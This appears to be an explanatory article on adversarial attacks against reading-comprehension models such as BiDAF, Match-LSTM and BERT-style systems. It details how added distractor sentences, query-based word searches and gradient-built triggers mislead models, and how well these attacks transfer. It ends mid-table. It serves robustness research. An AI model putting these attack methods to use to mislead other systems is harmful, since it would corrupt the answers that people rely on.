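# Model-agnostic and model-specific attacks on reading-comprehension systems: why one sentence can fool many models at once

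## What a reading-comprehension system does and what counts as fooling it

A reading-comprehension system is a program that takes a passage and a question about it and returns an answer. Researchers usually score such systems on thousands of questions whose answers people have already marked. Since 2017 they have also altered the passages in ways that should not confuse a human reader, to find out whether the systems still answer correctly. Some alterations mislead many different systems, while others sharply lower one system's score and do much less harm to the rest.

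Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, illustrate the method with a Wikipedia paragraph about Super Bowl 50. It says that Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that the previous record was held by John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" An ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies of one system that pool their scores) answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble now answered "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about a different man, a different number and a game that does not exist, and the sentence about Elway is still there.

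### The task and the score

The Super Bowl question comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the paragraph. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. A system gets no list of choices, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible spans.

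The collectors encouraged crowdworkers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the page. Wang and Jiang (2016) observed in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* that many of the questions still paraphrase a sentence of the passage, so matching words helps a system a great deal. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model that used hand-designed features, such as shared words and grammatical paths. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but often missed the exact span.

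The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap. The scorer ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and treats both the system's answer and the reference answer as unordered collections of words. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. F1 combines them:

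$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the system's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 0.5. It contains both reference words, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives this answer a score of 0. The answer "Jeff Dean" shares no words with the reference "John Elway", so it scores 0 on both measures.

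Each test question has at least three reference answers from different people. The scorer takes the best match among them and averages over all questions, so a system with an F1 of 75 has not necessarily answered three in four questions correctly. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against the others', the F1 was 86.8, mostly because people disagree about where an answer begins and ends. The human F1 for the later version of the dataset, which most of the literature uses, is 91.2.

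### How a system picks a span

Jia and Liang developed their attacks on two systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, which both predict where the answer starts and ends. Match-LSTM, by Wang and Jiang, goes through the passage word by word, computes how strongly each word matches each word of the question, and then picks a start and an end. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which computes the similarity between every passage word and every question word and uses these similarities to relate the passage to the question and the question to the passage. It then assigns each position a probability of being the start and another of being the end, and returns the span for which the product of the two is highest.

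BERT-style models, which are trained first on a large body of general text and then on examples of one task, keep this last step. *BERT* (2018) describes a network that takes the question and passage together as one sequence and produces a vector *T<sub>i</sub>* for each word. Training on SQuAD adds only two vectors, *S* for starts and *E* for ends. The score of the span from word *i* to word *j* is *S·T<sub>i</sub>* + *E·T<sub>j</sub>*, and the model returns the highest-scoring span as its answer. Because the model turns these scores into probabilities with an exponential, the span with the largest sum of scores also has the largest product of start and end probabilities, which is what BiDAF chooses.

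The system therefore picks the highest-scoring span, and on the original SQuAD it has to pick one even if the best score is low. An extra sentence adds new candidate spans. If one of them resembles an answer closely enough, it can outscore the correct span, even though the sentence containing the correct span is unchanged. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage does not answer. BERT handles these by comparing the best span's score with a separate score for "no answer". That option does not solve the Super Bowl case, where an answer exists and the model has to choose the right one.

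Systems improved quickly by the ordinary score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that the best F1 on the original SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to 95.38 in 2020, passing the human score in September 2018.

### Adversaries and adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function *A*. It takes an example, which consists of a passage *p*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a*, and optionally a model *f*. It returns a new example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). If *v* is the F1 score of the model's answer on one example, and *D* is the set of test examples, ordinary accuracy is the average of *v* over *D*. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the adversary has altered every example:

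$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

The adversary *A* can take the model *f* as an optional input. If it ignores *f*, all models take the same altered test, so their scores are directly comparable. If it uses *f*, each model gets its own test, and the score measures how far that adversary could lower that model's performance.

The number is meaningful only if the new example meets two conditions. It must be valid, meaning that a human would still judge *a′* to be the correct answer to *q′* given *p′*, and it must be close to the original. For images, closeness can be measured by how much the pixels change. Text has no such convenient measure, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and Jia and Liang define closeness only loosely. In practice, they keep the new example close by leaving the question and the original passage unchanged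 and adding one sentence. They put it at the end because a sentence at the beginning would take the place of the topic sentence, and one in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

Jia and Liang checked the validity of their altered passages by testing people on them. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 when each passage had one added sentence that was not selected for its effect on the reader. When the test instead kept the worst result from up to five different added sentences, human F1 fell to 79.5. Much of that larger fall comes from the scoring. A reader who slips at random on 5% of questions will slip at least once in five tries about 23% of the time, even if the added sentences have no effect. When people got the original question right but the altered version wrong,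 they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases. Jia and Liang also read 100 passages on which the BiDAF ensemble had failed and found one where the added sentence could pass for a real answer, because their procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks on image classifiers by how much access to the model they need, and attacks on text models can be sorted the same way. Jia and Liang's attacks cover the lower levels of access. The attack in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) needs the highest level.

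| Access | What the attacker learns | Attack on SQuAD | Name in the image literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about any model | AddOneSent adds a random sentence that people have approved | none |
| Single answers | The model's final answer to each query | AddSent tries each approved sentence and keeps the most damaging | Decision-based |
| Answer probabilities | How likely the model rates each possible answer | AddAny searches for ten words that lower the expected F1 | Score-based |
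| Gradients | How the model's error would change with each input word | The triggers of Wallace and colleagues | Gradient-based |

Probabilities help an attacker more than a final answer does. Most single-word changes leave the answer the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the search is moving in the right direction, but almost every change shifts the probabilities a little. Gradients help even more, because they let an attacker estimate from one calculation the effect of replacing a given word with any other in the vocabulary. AddAny tries its candidates one at a time and can need thousands of queries for one example.

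Security researchers often use coarser categories. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks, which assume little or none, and grey-box attacks, which fall in between. Under this scheme AddOneSent and AddAny are both black-box, even though AddOneSent chooses its sentences without trying them on a model and AddAny chooses its words by querying one particular model many times.

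"No access" can also mislead. An attacker who cannot reach the target may train a substitute, use its gradients to build an attack, and then use that attack on the target. This requires no access to the target, but the attack still depends on a model. From here on, a *model-agnostic* attack is one made without querying or inspecting any model and then used unchanged against all of them. Jia and Liang call this "model-independent". A *model-specific* attack is one chosen or optimised using the answers, probabilities or gradients of a particular model. AddSent is therefore model-specific, but only mildly, because the model just picks from a short list that people and rules have already produced.

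### Without a model, on many models, on many inputs

An attack may be made without using a model, work on many models, or work on many inputs. These properties are easily confused, but none guarantees the others.

Rules and crowdworkers produce AddOneSent's sentences without consulting a model. Each sentence is written for a single question, so one about Jeff Dean's jersey would not work against a passage on rainfall. Existing models did influence the design of the attack, because Jia and Liang started from a hunch about how such systems go wrong and developed their methods while looking at BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then ran the finished attack on twelve other systems, which are a better test of whether it is general because they played no part in its development.

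An attack can work on many inputs without being model-agnostic, as the triggers of Wallace and colleagues show. A trigger is a fixed string of words that an attacker attaches to any passage. Wallace and colleagues built one around the words "new york" for questions that begin with "where". The attack is highly model-specific because they used the gradients of a BiDAF model to build the string. When they put this string in front of the passages of 478 such questions, none of which they had used to build it, BiDAF answered exactly "new york" 46.7% of the time.

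The only way to find out whether an attack works on many models is to test it on them. *Transfer* is the extent to which an attack built on one model also makes another fail. The "new york" string transferred poorly, succeeding only 5.9% of the time on a version of BiDAF that uses a different kind of word vector, called ELMo. But the string for "why" questions, which came from the same procedure and the same original model, succeeded 31.6% of the time on that model and 49.7% on the ELMo version. Transfer was more consistent in a test on image classifiers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that a single pattern of noise, computed on one network and added to many pictures, had a fooling ratio above 53% on every other architecture tested.

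"Universal" in these titles refers mainly to inputs. A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), also uses it for one sequence that applies to any input to a chosen model. The term *input-agnostic trigger* is safer because it leaves open how many models the string affects.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

The best-known attacks on image classifiers exploit *oversensitivity*. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice changes the classifier's label, even though the picture still shows the same thing. Jia and Liang targeted the opposite weakness, which they call *overstability*, where a model fails to respond to a small change of wording that alters the meaning. They illustrate this with the sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Only the first could answer a question about where Tesla moved in 1880,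 but an overstable model accepts either.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the contrast formally. Let *f(x)* be the model's label for an input *x*, let *O(x)* be the label a human would give, and let *x\** be a version of *x* within some small distance of it. Then:

- the model is too sensitive if *f(x\*)* ≠ *f(x)* although *O(x\*)* = *O(x)*;
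- the model is too stable if *f(x\*)* = *f(x)* although *O(x\*)* ≠ *O(x)*.

The Super Bowl example can fit either definition, depending on what counts as the input *x*. If *x* is the whole passage, the added sentence changes the model's answer but not the right answer, which looks like oversensitivity. If *x* is a sentence that would really answer the question, the Jeff Dean sentence is a near copy with a different meaning, and the model fails to distinguish the two. Jia and Liang's term, overstability, describes the second comparison, which is the one that explains why the added sentence works. The term fits AddAny's word strings less well, because they are gibberish and not near copies of any meaningful sentence.

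*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) provides some direct evidence for overstability. It measured how much each word of a question contributes to a model's answer. In "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", the word "Super" contributed little. Added sentences tended to fool the model when they altered such a word, and to fail when they left out a word that contributed a lot.

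Image classifiers can be overstable too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activity. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and overstable models still labelled it a 3. They also found that making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it more overstable. One classifier they attacked was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change below a set size. When they altered images by hand within that limit so that people read a different digit, the classifier agreed with the people only 12% of the time.

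## One inserted sentence against sixteen systems

Jia and Liang produced the Jeff Dean sentence with AddSent, a procedure that turns a question into a statement about something else. They ran AddSent and AddOneSent, a version that needs no access to any system, on sixteen published systems. On four of the sixteen, they also ran AddAny and AddCommon, which search for strings of words that lower a system's score, whether or not the strings make sense.

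### How AddSent writes a sentence

AddSent first changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms in WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with close neighbours in GloVe, a set of vectors that places words with similar uses near each other. A neighbour must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, unless none of the nearest 100 words qualifies. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A statement about NBC's foreign business does not contradict one about ABC's domestic business, so the correct answer stays correct. If AddSent finds no word to change, it leaves the passage unchanged.

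It then needs a wrong answer that looks like a right one. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types, mostly by part of speech and by whether they name a person, a place and so on, and picked one fake answer for each type by hand. Their software classed the true answer to the ABC question as a proper noun but did not recognise it as any particular kind of name, so the fake answer is "Central Park". TextFlint's *MRC Sample Class*, part of a toolkit for testing language systems, borrows heavily from their code but lists other stock answers. It replaces a person with "Jeff Dean", a place with "Chicago", an organisation with "Stark Industries" and a plural noun with "hamsters", and it uses "aliens" if no rule fits.

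About 50 handwritten rules then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule applies to questions made up of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. It puts "of" and the fake answer between the two phrases. For the ABC question, the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

The rules often produce bad English. For example, they turn "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" into "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." Five crowdworkers therefore edit each sentence independently, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. This leaves at most five sentences. Sometimes it leaves none, and the passage again stays unchanged. In their talk on the paper, Jia and Liang show three versions for the Tesla question: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago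 in 1881", "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago."

The steps so far use no reading-comprehension system. AddSent then adds each approved sentence to the passage in turn, runs the system under attack, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks one approved sentence at random and uses it for every system. Since the approved sentences are mostly rewordings of a single statement, the gap between a system's two scores shows roughly how much its answers depend on how that statement is phrased.

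### Searching for damaging words

Grammatical sentences are a tiny part of what an attacker could add to a passage. AddAny drops the requirement of grammar and looks for any ten words that do damage. It starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text, and visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and queries the model about each resulting passage. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1:

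$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{s} P_f(s)\, F_1(s, a)$$

Here *s* runs over the possible answers, *P<sub>f</sub>(s)* is the model's probability for each, and *a* is the correct answer. The search ends as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. If that doesn't happen within three passes over the ten positions, AddAny adds four new random strings and searches from all five for up to three more passes.

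Jia and Liang show a search of this kind for the Tesla question, whose correct answer is "Prague". The search starts from "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". An early step replaces "theory" with "city", and the next replaces "applied" with "what". The final string is "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the BiDAF ensemble answers "medical". The question has eight words, so each of the ten positions in the string has up to 28 candidates. One pass over the string takes about 280 queries, and a full search takes about 5,000.

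AddCommon works the same way but uses only the common words. For the same passage, it found "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the ensemble answered "york hotel".

An added string can also cause a wrong answer without containing it. One question asked which act sets the terms for judging whether someone is sane enough to sit in the Scottish Parliament. The passage names the correct act, the Mental Health Act of 2003, but also the British Nationality Act 1981. When AddCommon added "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor", the ensemble switched its answer from the first act to the second. A model's score for a span depends on the words around it, so added words can change the ranking of spans already in the passage.

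### The scores

Jia and Liang measured F1 on SQuAD's development set because the test set is not public. They used a random sample of 1,000 questions because AddAny and AddCommon were too slow to run on more. Both searches also need probabilities that some systems did not provide, so Jia and Liang ran them only on the four systems they had used during development.

| System | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
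|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

AddAny reduces the four systems' average F1 to 6.7, so it can fool them on almost any question. AddCommon differs only in that it can't use the question's words, and it leaves the average at 46.1. Allowing those words therefore lowers F1 by nearly 40 more points. AddOneSent leaves the average at 43.4, so one sentence that resembles the question, written without using any model, does slightly more harm than a search that queries the model thousands of times but can't use the question's words.

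The ensemble scores suggest that one sentence can fool many models because the models tend to make the same mistake on it. Ensembles score 11 to 12 points more than single models under AddCommon, which adds random common words. Under AddOneSent, which adds a sentence that imitates the question, they score only 1 to 3 points more, a smaller lead than they have on the original passages. Pooling several copies of a system helps when the copies make different mistakes, which they apparently do to some extent under AddCommon but mostly don't under AddOneSent. Pooling gives little protection against AddAny, though, because AddAny runs its search against the pooled scores.

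Across all sixteen systems, average F1 falls from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. The average under AddOneSent works out at 46.6. A randomly chosen sentence therefore causes about three-quarters of the loss that the most damaging sentence causes. Here is a selection of the systems:

| System | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | Share of F1 lost to AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 | 39% |
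| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 | 42% |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 30% |
| jNet | 78.6 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 40% |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 29% |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 49.5 | 39.5 | 35% |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 45% |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 | 35% |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 40% |

The sixteen systems each lose between 29% (the Mnemonic Reader) and 45% (the single Match-LSTM) of their score to a sentence chosen without regard to the system being tested. A system's ordinary score is a poor guide to how much it loses. Dynamic Chunk Reader's ordinary score is almost 11 points below the SEDT ensemble's, but under AddSent it scores nearly 3 points higher.

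These averages probably understate the effect, because they include questions for which AddSent produced no usable sentence. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 1,787 items in the released AddOneSent file and 3,560 in the AddSent file. Both files appear to include the 1,000 original passages. If they do, about 787 questions received an added sentence, with a little over three approved versions each in the AddSent file, and the other 213 did not change. The average loss under AddOneSent is 29 points over all 1,000 questions, which would be about 37 points on the questions that changed.

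*EXCISE* (2026) also compares selected sentences with random ones, testing two newer language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions. Each inserted sentence promotes one wrong option. Selecting that option instead of drawing it at random lowered accuracy by between 3.5 and 6.1 points, and selecting the phrasing lowered it further by an amount in the same range. The average gap between AddOneSent and AddSent, where only the phrasing varies, is 10 points of F1. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but in both tests the same distracting content does more harm in some wordings than in others.

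### The simplest system and the most robust one

Fifteen of the sixteen systems are neural networks. The other is the logistic-regression baseline that Rajpurkar and colleagues built when they released SQuAD. It scores each candidate answer by adding up the weights of hand-designed features, which number 180 million when every combination of words is counted separately, and it has no hidden layers or attention mechanism. AddOneSent cuts its F1 from 50.4 to 30.4, a 40% loss, the same proportion as jNet's.

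The baseline's features show why. Some measure how many words a candidate's sentence shares with the question, which helps the model find the right sentence. Others record the candidate's part of speech and the question word, which helps it choose the right type of answer. A third group records the grammatical path from a shared word to the candidate. AddSent's sentences score well on all three groups because each is a lightly edited question with an answer of the right type in place of the question word.

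The sentence containing the true answer often matches the question's grammar less closely than the inserted sentence does. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much the grammar of each question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. They found that the baseline's score drops as the difference grows, while human scores hold steady. For the sentences that AddSent makes, the difference is close to zero.

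The weakness therefore can't be limited to neural networks. But all sixteen systems learned from the same SQuAD training questions, so the data could still be the cause.

The Mnemonic Reader held up best, about 6 points ahead of the rest. Jia and Liang suggest that its self-alignment layer may be responsible. Most systems of the period compared each word of the passage with the words of the question. A self-alignment layer also compares each word of the passage with all the others, which lets the model connect words that are far apart (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2017, *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*).

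One question in Jia and Liang's talk asks after what year the number of new Huguenot colonists declined. According to the passage, the largest group of Huguenots arrived in 1688 and 1689, quite a few came as late as 1700, and "thereafter, the numbers declined". To find 1700, a reader has to link "Huguenots" at the start with "declined" at the end. The added sentence puts colonists, a decline and a year together: "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675." The BiDAF ensemble answered "1675". Jia and Liang hypothesize that a model that gathers scattered evidence will be more confident in the true answer, so the fake one will be less likely to outscore it.

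Later results give this idea mixed support. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested a version of BiDAF with ELMo word vectors and self-attention, a similar mechanism. AddSent cut its F1 by half, from 84.65 to 42.45. That is a smaller loss than plain BiDAF's 55% but a larger one than the single Mnemonic Reader's 41%, so self-attention did not bring BiDAF up to the Mnemonic Reader's level, even with better word vectors.

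Other systems improved on the Mnemonic Reader, but each changed several things at once. *FusionNet* (2017) reports 51.4 on AddSent and 60.7 on AddOneSent for an ensemble that combines self-alignment with a new way of relating the passage to the question. Hu and colleagues reached 58.5 and 67.0 with a later model that repeats self-alignment three times, but they also added ELMo vectors and a new training method. *QANet* (2018) describes a system that uses self-attention and did about as well as the Mnemonic Reader, but attributes its robustness to the noisy extra examples in its training data. A direct test of self-alignment would remove that layer and repeat the attack. Hu and colleagues removed parts of their model one at a time, but measured the effect only on unaltered passages.

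### Whether the sentences mislead people

AddOneSent lowered people's F1 by only 3.4 points, compared with an average of 29 for the systems. The attack would prove little if the added sentences had misled people as much.

Humans lose more under AddSent mostly because they make careless slips over several tries, and the systems' scores include no such loss. In their talk, Jia and Liang say that a model always gives the same answer to the same passage, while three crowdworkers are a small and noisy sample of what people would say. When all three disagreed, Jia and Liang picked one of their answers at random.

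Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. Besides the one that could pass for a real answer, seven had small grammatical mistakes, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", but none was hard to understand.

Jia and Liang could not test AddAny on people because the search needs too many queries. Instead, they read 100 of its successful strings and found none that contradicted the correct answer. They argue that incoherent text can't be evidence for anything, so a model that takes its answer from such text is plainly wrong.

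A few flawed sentences make little difference when scores fall by 40 points, but they matter more as systems improve. Wang and Bansal trained a model on passages with added sentences until it scored 78.91 on AddSent, then examined its remaining errors. In 46 of them, the model chose words from the added sentence. Some of these sentences were malformed and did answer the question, so the score counted reasonable answers as mistakes.

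Two reviewers similarly checked 100 of the altered medical questions in *EXCISE*, and neither found one in which the inserted sentence changed the correct option.

### What the systems answered instead

To isolate the effect of the added sentence, Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four main systems had answered exactly right before the attack. When AddSent made a system fail on one of these, the system took its new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in only about a quarter of their failures. The added sentence almost always fooled the systems by supplying a span that outscored the correct one. If it had merely disrupted their reading of the passage, many of their wrong answers would have come from elsewhere in it.

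In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model returned an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so it can place the start in the original text and the end in the added sentence, then return everything in between. The BiDAF ensemble returned answers this long in 1.6% of its failures. Match-LSTM never does because a fixed rule limits its answer length.

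Jia and Liang also took 100 of the sentences that fooled the BiDAF ensemble and sorted them by what AddSent had changed. A name differed from the question in 75 of them, an antonym had replaced a word in 33, and a number or date differed in 17, with some sentences in more than one group. In seven, the crowdworkers had made changes of their own. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", which is about another country and describes no method. The model answered "corruption".

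Short questions were safer than long ones. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under attack, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question to make the added sentence. After one change, the sentence still closely matches a long question but can have almost nothing to do with a short one.

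## The view that tuned attacks exploit one model's own quirks

According to one view, the more closely an attacker fits an attack to one model, the more the attack depends on that model's quirks, so even a very damaging attack may not reveal a flaw that other models share. AddAny leaves the BiDAF ensemble with an F1 of 2.7, while AddSent, which can only choose among a few approved sentences, leaves it with 34.2. On this view, AddAny's larger effect doesn't show that it found a more serious weakness.

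This view is a version of the usual argument about overfitting. A trained network's weights depend partly on their random starting values and the order of the training examples. Two copies of one system, trained separately, can therefore score the same on ordinary questions but rank the spans of a strange passage differently. A search that tries thousands of strings on one copy and keeps whatever lowers its score will exploit that copy's quirks along with any real weakness. With enough freedom, the search could succeed on nearly every question without finding anything that works on other models.

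If this view is right, an attack tuned on one system should work much less well on another, and the drop should be larger if the search that produced the attack had fewer constraints. The attack should also work less well on a copy of the same system retrained on the same data from a different random start. Attacks tuned on several models at once should transfer better than attacks tuned on one.

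### How much damage carries over

Jia and Liang tested each of their four main systems on the altered passages that AddSent and AddAny had produced for the other three. The table gives the F1 scores, with a row for each set of passages and a column for each system that answered the questions.

| Passages | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
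| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent built on Match-LSTM, single | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent built on Match-LSTM, ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent built on BiDAF, single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddSent built on BiDAF, ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny built on Match-LSTM, single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
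| AddAny built on Match-LSTM, ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny built on BiDAF, single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| AddAny built on BiDAF, ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

A simple ratio makes the two attacks comparable. The *share of damage carried over* is the score a system loses to an attack built elsewhere, divided by the score it loses to the same kind of attack built on itself:

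$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score under the attack built elsewhere}}{\text{original score} - \text{score under the attack built on this system}}$$

In the last column, the BiDAF ensemble scores 80.0 on the original passages and 34.2 when AddSent picks sentences by querying the ensemble, a loss of 45.8 points. Sentences picked for the single Match-LSTM lower the ensemble's score to 39.1, a loss of 40.9 points, so the share is 40.9 / 45.8, or about 89%. For AddAny, the ensemble loses 77.3 points to strings built using its own outputs and 19.1 to strings built using the single Match-LSTM's, so the share is about 25%.

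The other columns look similar. For AddSent, the share is between 85% and 93% for every pair of systems. For AddAny, it is between 20% and 38% when the attack moves between Match-LSTM and BiDAF, in either direction. When an AddAny attack moves between the single and ensemble versions of one system, the share ranges from 33% (single Match-LSTM to its ensemble) to 71% (BiDAF ensemble to single BiDAF).

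AddAny's shares are low partly because it does so much damage to its own target, which makes the denominator large. But its strings also do little damage to other systems in absolute terms. When strings tuned on Match-LSTM are used against BiDAF, or the reverse, they always lower the new system's score by less than AddOneSent does, even though AddOneSent uses no model. An attacker who could not query the BiDAF ensemble would do better to add a random approved sentence, which lowers the ensemble's score by 33.1 points, than a string tuned on Match-LSTM with thousands of queries.

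Strings tuned on an ensemble transfer better, as the view predicts. When moved from one architecture to the other, AddAny strings built on a single model keep 20% to 26% of their damage, while those built on an ensemble keep 33% to 38%. An ensemble pools the scores of several copies of a model, so a string that fools it can't rely as much on the peculiarities of one copy.

AddAny's stopping rule may exaggerate the contrast. The search stops at its first success, so many strings may be only just strong enough to fool the target model. A longer search, which Jia and Liang did not try, might produce strings that fool other models more often.

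### Do the same wordings fool different systems?

AddSent's high shares are less impressive than they look because it has only a few rewordings to choose from. If a question has only one approved sentence, AddSent adds that sentence for every system. AddOneSent, which queries no model, lowers the BiDAF ensemble's score by 33.1 points, 72% of the drop AddSent causes when it queries that ensemble. Most of AddSent's damage therefore doesn't depend on querying a model and would carry over whatever the systems had in common.

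Sentences chosen to do the most damage to one model also do more damage to other models than random sentences do. The BiDAF ensemble scores 46.9 on AddOneSent, which adds a random sentence, but 39.1 when the added sentences are the worst ones for the single Match-LSTM model. If each model reacted to wording in its own way, the ensemble's score would have stayed at about 46.9. Choosing the worst sentences for the ensemble itself lowers its score 12.7 points below AddOneSent, so those chosen for Match-LSTM achieve 7.8 of those points, or 61%. For the other pairs that cross between the two architectures, the figure is between 47% and 65%.

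Jia and Liang also conclude that a sentence that fools one model is more likely to fool another, since they find that transferred AddSent examples are harder than AddOneSent examples. The systems thus share a general weakness for sentences that resemble the question, and to a large extent they also fail on the same wordings of a given statement. The remaining third to half of the extra damage does not carry over, which suggests that even this mild form of tuning picks up some quirks of the targeted model.

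*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) extended the comparison to three BERT-style models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, using exact match instead of F1. RoBERTa scores 85.8 on the original passages, 70.3 under AddOneSent and 61.5 when AddSent picks sentences by querying RoBERTa itself. It scores 67.8 on sentences picked for the single Match-LSTM and 66.0 on those picked for BERT. These drops below the AddOneSent score are 28% and 49% of the 8.8-point drop caused by querying RoBERTa itself. BERT and XLNet are also more vulnerable to sentences picked for another large BERT-style model than to those picked for Match-LSTM. Models that are built and trained alike seem to be more similar in their sensitivity to particular wordings.

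### What happens when the same system is trained again

Match-LSTM and BiDAF differ in both design and random initialization, so the AddSent and AddAny comparisons so far can't separate the two effects. If quirks belong to one trained copy of a model, an attack tuned on that copy should be weaker against another copy with the same design.

Aspillaga and colleagues produced some incidental evidence on this. They could not obtain the trained Match-LSTM that Jia and Liang had attacked, so they trained a new one from the published code and tested it on the AddAny strings built against the original. The original model had an F1 of 7.6 on those strings, which means at most 7.6% of its answers were exactly right, since exact match cannot exceed F1. The new model got 38.3% exactly right, compared with 60.8% on passages without the strings.

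The change is even larger for AddCommon, which does not use the question's words. AddCommon strings reduced the original model's F1 score of 71.4 by 32.5 points, or nearly half, but reduced the new copy's exact-match score of 60.8 by 5.0 points, or about a twelfth. Most of the strings' effect on the original model apparently depended on its particular trained weights. The comparison is rough because the measures differ and the two copies may differ in more than their random start.

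Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, ran a more controlled test, using people instead of a search program. Crowdworkers wrote questions about ordinary passages, saw how a model answered, and kept trying until it got one wrong. Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that fooled the model, in separate sets for BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. This attack is model-specific because which questions are kept depends on the model's answers. They then retrained each model ten times on the same data, varying only the random initialization and the order of the examples.

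| Model | F1 of the copy that people tried to beat | Average F1 of retrained copies |
|---|---|---|
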